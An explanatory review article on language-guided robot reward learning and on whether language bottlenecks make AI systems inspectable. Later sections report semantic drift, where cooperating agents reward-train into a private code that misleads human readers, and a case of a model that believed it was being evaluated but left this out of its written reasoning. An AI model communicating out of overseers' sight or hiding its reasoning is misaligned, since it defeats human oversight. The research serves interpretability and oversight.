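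The robot plans the best movement it can under its current reward. A language model, GPT-4o in the experiments, then receives this movement, the user's demonstration and a description of the task. It suggests the feature most likely to explain the difference between the movement and the demonstration, and writes code to measure that feature. ALGAE adds the feature to the list, estimates the weights again and compares the new plan with the demonstration. If they still differ too much, it repeats the process.

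Peng and colleagues scored each learned reward by the movements it produced, from 0 for the worst possible to 1 for the best. ALGAE scored 0.99 or 1.00 in simple mazes. The table gives its scores for a simulated robot arm carrying coffee, after the researchers moved the relevant object to a new place.

| What the user cares about | ALGAE | Language model lists features | Language model sets features and weights | No selection of features |
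|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the laptop | 0.93 | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| Height above the table | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.31 |
| Keeping the cup upright | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| Distance from the person | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.44 |

The language model did worse when it had to list features without seeing a demonstration, because it included many irrelevant ones. However, ALGAE's lead is clear only for the laptop. The other differences are small compared with the variation between runs, and for distance from the person, ALGAE has no lead over the version that also set the weights. ALGAE's advantage was larger on a real Spot robot than in simulation, because the cluttered rooms had more irrelevant objects for the language model to include.

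The ALGAE experiments also decided when to stop adding features by comparing movements using the true features, which the robot was supposed to discover and which would not be available in a home. Peng and colleagues suggest that a person could make this judgement instead. They also acknowledge that ALGAE works only when the language model's expectations agree with the behaviour the user wants. The prompt for the coffee task made agreement more likely by stating that the cup was fragile and might slip.

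### Masked IRL and FLEX

Andreea Bobu, a roboticist at MIT and a co-author of ALGAE, has continued this line of work with other collaborators. Andreas did not co-author either system described here.

Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025), in *Masked IRL*, trained one reward network to follow many different instructions. For each instruction, a language model marks which of 19 numbers describing the scene are relevant. Deleting the others would be risky, because one mistaken mark could hide something essential. Masked IRL leaves them in place and adds a penalty during training:

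masking loss = Σ over irrelevant numbers j of | r(scene with j changed at random) − r(scene) |

Here r is the predicted reward. The penalty is large if changing a supposedly irrelevant number changes r. The network is trained to minimize this penalty, multiplied by a chosen weight, plus a loss that measures how badly it explains the demonstrations. If the language model has wrongly marked a number as irrelevant, the network can still learn to use it from the demonstrations.

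Masked IRL borrows ALGAE's use of contrast to interpret vague instructions. A language model compares the demonstration with the shortest path between the same two points and rewrites the instruction to explain the difference. For example, "stay close" becomes "stay close to the surface of the table" (Shipps, 2026, *LLMs help robots understand vague instructions and focus on key details*). Masked IRL performed up to 15 per cent better than earlier methods that learned rewards from language and demonstrations, and needed up to 4.7 times less data.

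FLEX, introduced in *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), lets people correct the list of features as the robot works. According to Chu's *AI-assisted learning platform helps robots reason beyond literal commands* (2026), Bobu led the study, and her co-authors included Nathan Dennler, Audrey Lee and Ilia Sucholutsky. LGA could only remove features and ALGAE could only add them, but FLEX can do both and can also make a feature more general. When a user types "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", FLEX adds distance from the laptop as a feature, broadens it to cover all electronic devices, and removes an irrelevant feature about a bowl.

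In a simulated navigation test scored from 0 to 1, FLEX and ALGAE both scored 1.00 when the robot only needed a new feature. When it needed a more general feature, FLEX scored 0.91 and ALGAE 0.59. When it needed all three kinds of edit, FLEX scored 0.99 and ALGAE 0.69. Asking the same language model to rewrite the whole list in one step gave scores between 0.64 and 0.99. Twelve participants who corrected a simulated arm rated FLEX significantly higher than ALGAE for performance and for understanding what they meant.

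The researchers told these participants which preference to teach. The robot had to keep coffee away from electronics, a lit candle away from flammable objects, and a bowling ball away from fragile ones. A language model can guess all three preferences from common knowledge. The FLEX team acknowledges that the method fails for personal or counterintuitive preferences.

### The cost of relying on what someone mentions

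Language helps in all these systems by identifying distinctions worth learning, such as where one skill ends, which parts of a program can vary, or which objects affect a movement. The learner therefore depends on someone mentioning the right distinctions. In policy sketches and LAPS, the person who writes the annotations or templates does this. LGA and its successors need much less human effort because a language model supplies distinctions that people leave out, but its additions reflect what people usually care about.

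Demonstrations only partly protect against this. Suppose a user guides the robot's arm around an old notebook that has sentimental value, and a laptop is lying beside it. ALGAE would ask the language model for the most likely explanation of the detour, which is the laptop. The robot would then learn to avoid the laptop, and would avoid the notebook only while the two were side by side.

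## Can people read what the system has learned?

The argument that people can inspect a system like L3 is that it acts on a sentence they understand, so they should also understand what it will do. Andreas and colleagues made a version of this argument when they introduced L3, and they compared the method to thinking out loud.

The argument depends on two unstated assumptions. The first is that the system uses words as people do. If "near" made L3 select yellow shapes, an English speaker who read the description would expect the wrong behaviour. The second is that the description covers everything important about what the system does. Someone who knows only that a driver stops at red lights cannot predict how that driver will park.

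### Wrong descriptions, right answers

On pictures, L3 often answered correctly, although Andreas and colleagues found that its descriptions "rarely match the ground truth". One reason they gave is that different descriptions can be true of the same four images, since a caption may identify an object by its shape, its colour or both. Another is that a partly correct description may be enough. In one of their examples, L3 only had to recognise that the concept involved a circle.

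Neither reason implies that L3 misuses words, but choosing descriptions by their loss does not rule that out. To check, researchers could show people an inferred description and a new picture, and ask them to predict L3's answer. Andreas and colleagues did not report such a test, but they found that the descriptions consistently captured part of the true concept, such as a shape or a spatial relation. A reader would therefore learn something from the descriptions, but perhaps not enough to predict a particular answer.

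L3's one safeguard against misusing words is that the weights that determine their meaning stay fixed during the search for a description. Fine-tuning in the treasure hunt removes this safeguard, because it changes the weights but not the instruction.

### How agents change what words mean

The risk is greater when both parts of a latent language policy learn from reward. (SL)³ trained its instructor and executor to match demonstrations, but Jacob, Lewis and Andreas (2021), in *Multitasking Inhibits Semantic Drift*, trained both parts to win a game. The reward depends on the executor's actions, not the instructor's words, so the pair can do well with a private code in which words no longer have their ordinary meaning. This change in how agents use words is called semantic drift.

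Jacob and colleagues analysed drift in a small game. The instructor sees a triangle or a square and sends the message "push red" or "push blue". The executor sees only the message and pushes a red or blue button. The pair earns a reward for pushing red after a triangle and blue after a square.

One number describes each agent. The instructor's number, θ_I, is the probability that it sends "push red" for a triangle and "push blue" for a square. The executor's number, θ_E, is the probability that it pushes the button named in the message. The pair succeeds if both agents use the words normally or if both reverse them:

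chance of success = θ_I θ_E + (1 − θ_I)(1 − θ_E)

Training moves each number in the direction that raises this chance. That direction depends on the partner's number. θ_I rises while θ_E is above ½ and falls while θ_E is below ½, and θ_E responds to θ_I in the same way.

Suppose that θ_I starts at 0.3 and θ_E at 0.6. The executor usually follows the words, but the instructor usually names the wrong button.

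| Stage of training | θ_I | θ_E | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.46 |
| Executor reaches ½ | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| End | 0 | 0 | 1 |

At first the agents adapt to each other, so the instructor names the right button more often and the executor more often does the opposite of what it is told. The executor changes faster because the instructor's number is further from ½. Once θ_E falls below ½, the instructor does better by naming the wrong button, and both numbers fall to 0. The instructor then sends "push blue" for every triangle, and the executor pushes red. The chance of success rises throughout, so someone who watched only the score would see nothing wrong.

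Jacob and colleagues proved that drift occurs whenever the two starting numbers add up to less than 1. They then showed how a second game can prevent it. The second game reverses the rewards, so a triangle calls for blue and a square for red. The two games have separate instructors but share one executor.

If both instructors start at 0.3, the one in the original game usually names the wrong button, which gives the executor a reason to reverse the words. The one in the second game usually names the right button, which gives the executor an equally strong reason to follow them, so the two effects cancel at first. But the executor follows the words 60 per cent of the time, so each instructor does better by naming the button that its own game rewards. As the instructors improve, the executor has more reason to follow the words than to reverse them, and θ_E rises to 1.

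The proof applies only to agents that are each described by a single number, and that description already assumes that different messages lead to different actions. The proof also requires the instructors to start with the same number. If the instructor in the original game started at 0.3 and the other instructor at 0.8, both would usually name the wrong button, and under the equations an executor that started at 0.6 would again fall to 0.

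### Drift in a larger game

Jacob and colleagues tested the idea in MiniRTS, a strategy game in which players gather resources, build armies and try to destroy an opponent's base. The agents first learned from 5,392 games played by pairs of people, with an instructor writing instructions and an executor carrying them out. The artificial instructor could choose only from the 500 most common human instructions, so its messages stayed in ordinary English, but their meaning could still drift once the researchers trained the two agents together on wins and losses.

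For multitask training, the researchers created two more versions of the rules by changing the units' strengths. Each of the three versions had its own instructor, but all shared one executor. To test whether an executor still understood human instructions, the researchers paired it with the original instructor, which had only imitated people. They also measured how often the executor trained a different kind of unit from the one named in the instruction, and added up the rates for each kind named. A total of zero would mean that it always trained the unit named.

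| Executor's training | Wins with its own instructor (%) | Wins with the human-imitating instructor (%) | Mismatched build orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original rules only | 65.7 | 48.4 | 2.98 |
| Three versions of the rules | 76.5 | 60.7 | 1.98 |

The multitask executor won more often than the single-task executor with the human-imitating instructor, but it was also the stronger player with its own instructor. Switching to the human-imitating instructor lowered its win rate by about 16 points and the single-task executor's by about 17, so the win rates are weak evidence of a difference in drift. The build orders are better evidence because they allow a direct comparison between words and actions. Multitask training reduced the mismatches by a third, but many remained.

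Even the single-task executor kept much of the ordinary meaning of the instructions. It won 48.4 per cent of games when paired with the instructor trained to imitate people, compared with 30.3 per cent for the original pair before any training on wins and losses.

Some words were more likely than others to drift in meaning. Spearmen were slightly stronger than swordsmen overall, so an executor that built spearmen when told to build swordsmen tended to win more, and training rewarded it for doing so. A person reading the messages would then expect the wrong army.

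### A rule that covers part of the behaviour

A sentence can also mislead by leaving things out. Srivastava, Colas and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Learning with a Language Bottleneck*, a paper they revised in 2025 or later, deliberately used rules that did not describe the whole policy. Andreas is a co-author. Their method, PLLB, repeats three steps:

1. The agent attempts the task and records its rewards.
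2. A language model compares the best attempts with the worst and writes a rule that could explain the difference.
3. The agent continues learning, with the rule influencing which actions it prefers.

In the maze experiments, the agent keeps a table of values, Q, which estimates the future reward of each action in each position. A language model reads the rule and the agent's current situation, and gives a probability π to each possible move. While learning, the agent favours the action with the highest value of

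Q(position, action) + λ log π(action | situation, rule)

where λ sets the strength of the rule. A move that contradicts the rule has a low probability and therefore a large penalty, but a high enough Q can outweigh it. After each round of learning, the agent's new policy simply takes the action with the highest Q. The rule affects that policy only through what the agent learned under its influence.

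The mazes were seven-by-seven grids with some cells coloured as clues. Red meant that the best move was south, and blue meant north and then east. The agent's table did not record colours, but the language model could mention them in a rule. Rules did not help the agent learn its first maze faster, but they did help it learn a new maze with the same colour code. The agent also adapted faster than the comparison agents when the code changed.

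All of the final rules included the red clue, and 60 per cent included the blue one. But when a language model chose moves from these rules alone, without the table, it never reached the goal within the time limit. The model was probably Llama 2, from 2023. A current model might reach the goal, but it would need knowledge that the rules do not contain, because they do not cover uncoloured cells. A reader can learn something true about the agent's strategy from the rules but cannot reconstruct its route.

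Partial rules can still be useful to people. Srivastava and colleagues asked 50 university students to solve a maze in which they could see only the cells they had visited and the walls they had hit. Some students received a rule that the agent had learned in a similar maze, some saw a map of that maze with arrows showing the best move in every cell, and the rest had no help. Students with the rule needed the fewest steps, and they rated it as more useful than the other group rated the map. Most of the arrows did not apply to the new maze, whereas the rule contained only the part that did. The study measured how well students could use the rule themselves, but inspection requires predicting the agent's moves, which they were not asked to do.

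A simpler experiment suggests that rules can also make behaviour easier to understand. A speaker had to tell a listener which two of five balls were blue, using only numbers. Any code would earn full reward if both agents agreed on it, but people prefer "1" to mean the first ball, "2" the second and so on. Agents guided by rules settled on this human code, while agents without rules settled on arbitrary ones. This is the reverse of semantic drift, but the content of the rules was not the only cause. When the researchers swapped the good and bad attempts before a language model wrote the rules, agents learned more slowly but still developed more human-like codes than agents without rules. The language model's existing bias towards sensible codes probably contributed.

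Srivastava and colleagues warn that a rule may create false trust, which could cause harm where safety matters, so they suggest that people verify the rules in such settings. Rules can also be too vague to help. One rule for describing photographs of birds was to convey a mood, such as the serenity of a snowy day.

The researchers did not compare their rules with a non-language bottleneck, such as a learned numerical code. They explain that such a code becomes meaningful only after training on many versions of a task, whereas a pretrained language model can write a usable rule for a single task. They add that rules written from swapped attempts performed worse, so the content of a rule matters. These are good reasons to use language when only one task is available. They leave open whether a numerical summary of the same successes and failures would guide learning equally well, though such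 a summary would not have helped the students.

### Asking the model to describe itself

Language models now often write out their reasoning before they answer, which looks like latent language on a large scale. This text is not a reliable account of how they reach their answers. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) cites "mixed-to-negative findings" from research on whether models' explanations reflect the process behind an answer. An answer can also depend on something the model never writes down. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) reports cases in tests of Claude Opus 4.6 where the model believed it was being evaluated but did not say so. The written reasoning may still contain useful information, but a reader cannot assume it is complete.

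Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found these cases with their own language bottleneck. One copy of a model turns its activations, the lists of numbers it computes as it runs, into a written description. Another copy tries to reconstruct the activations from that description. Reinforcement learning trains both copies to make the reconstruction accurate. Like an instructor and an executor, the two copies could in principle drift into a private code that still carries the information. The researchers acknowledge that the training does not directly reward faithful or readable descriptions, but they found that the descriptions became more informative during training. They also checked their main examples with other methods.

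In Zewe's profile of November 2026, Andreas suggests that instead of relying on external tools, researchers might "train models to talk about themselves in a way that is accurate". This changes the inspectability argument, because the model no longer has to act on the sentence. The sentence is a report about the model's behaviour that researchers can check by experiment.

*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Andreas's group, did this with multiple-choice questions. The researchers added a hint such as "Hint: B" to each question and recorded the model's answer with and without it. They then trained the model to predict whether removing the hint would change its answer, and to what. In a second task, the model had to predict how its output would change if the researchers replaced some of its activations. The table shows how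 often each explainer's prediction about Qwen3-8B, a small language model, was exactly right.

| Explainer | Removing a hint (%) | Replacing activations (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained to explain | 83.4 | 64.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained to explain Qwen3-8B | 58.1 | 54.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 8.9 | 5.0 |

The untrained model rarely predicted that a hint had affected its answer, although the researchers had chosen questions so that hints affected about half of its answers. Training greatly improved its predictions. After the same training, Llama-3.1-8B predicted Qwen3-8B's behaviour less well than Qwen3-8B did, which suggests that Qwen3-8B used information about itself that another model lacks.

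However, training a model to explain itself can change how it behaves. Li and colleagues compared the explanations with the original model's behaviour, so a trained model might have learned to describe how it used to behave. Guo, Ruis and colleagues tested this possibility in *Introspective Coupling* (2026) by training a model on explanations of its earlier behaviour and penalizing it for changing that behaviour. Its behaviour still changed somewhat. When the old and new behaviour required different explanations, the model's explanation fitted the new behaviour 79 per cent of the time for hints, 82 per cent for judgements about who was at fault in a story, and 63 per cent for refusals of requests. Without the penalty, behaviour changed more and the explanations fitted the old behaviour better.

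The group places this work in a wider programme in *Position* (Pres, Li and colleagues, 2026), which proposes scoring a model on whether its descriptions agree with its behaviour. Training can then improve the score by correcting the description or by changing the behaviour to match it. The group recommends combining this score with ordinary training on correct answers, because a model could otherwise achieve agreement trivially.

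The experiments so far are narrow. Guo and colleagues trained and tested each model on a single kind of influence. In their study and in the hint experiment, the question told the model which influence to consider. Neither study shows that a model can find an influence nobody thought to ask about, and people who inspect a system often do not know what to look for. Li and colleagues warn that better self-descriptions could lead people to rely on them too much. In high-stakes settings, they recommend always checking them against direct experiments or methods that examine the model's internal workings.
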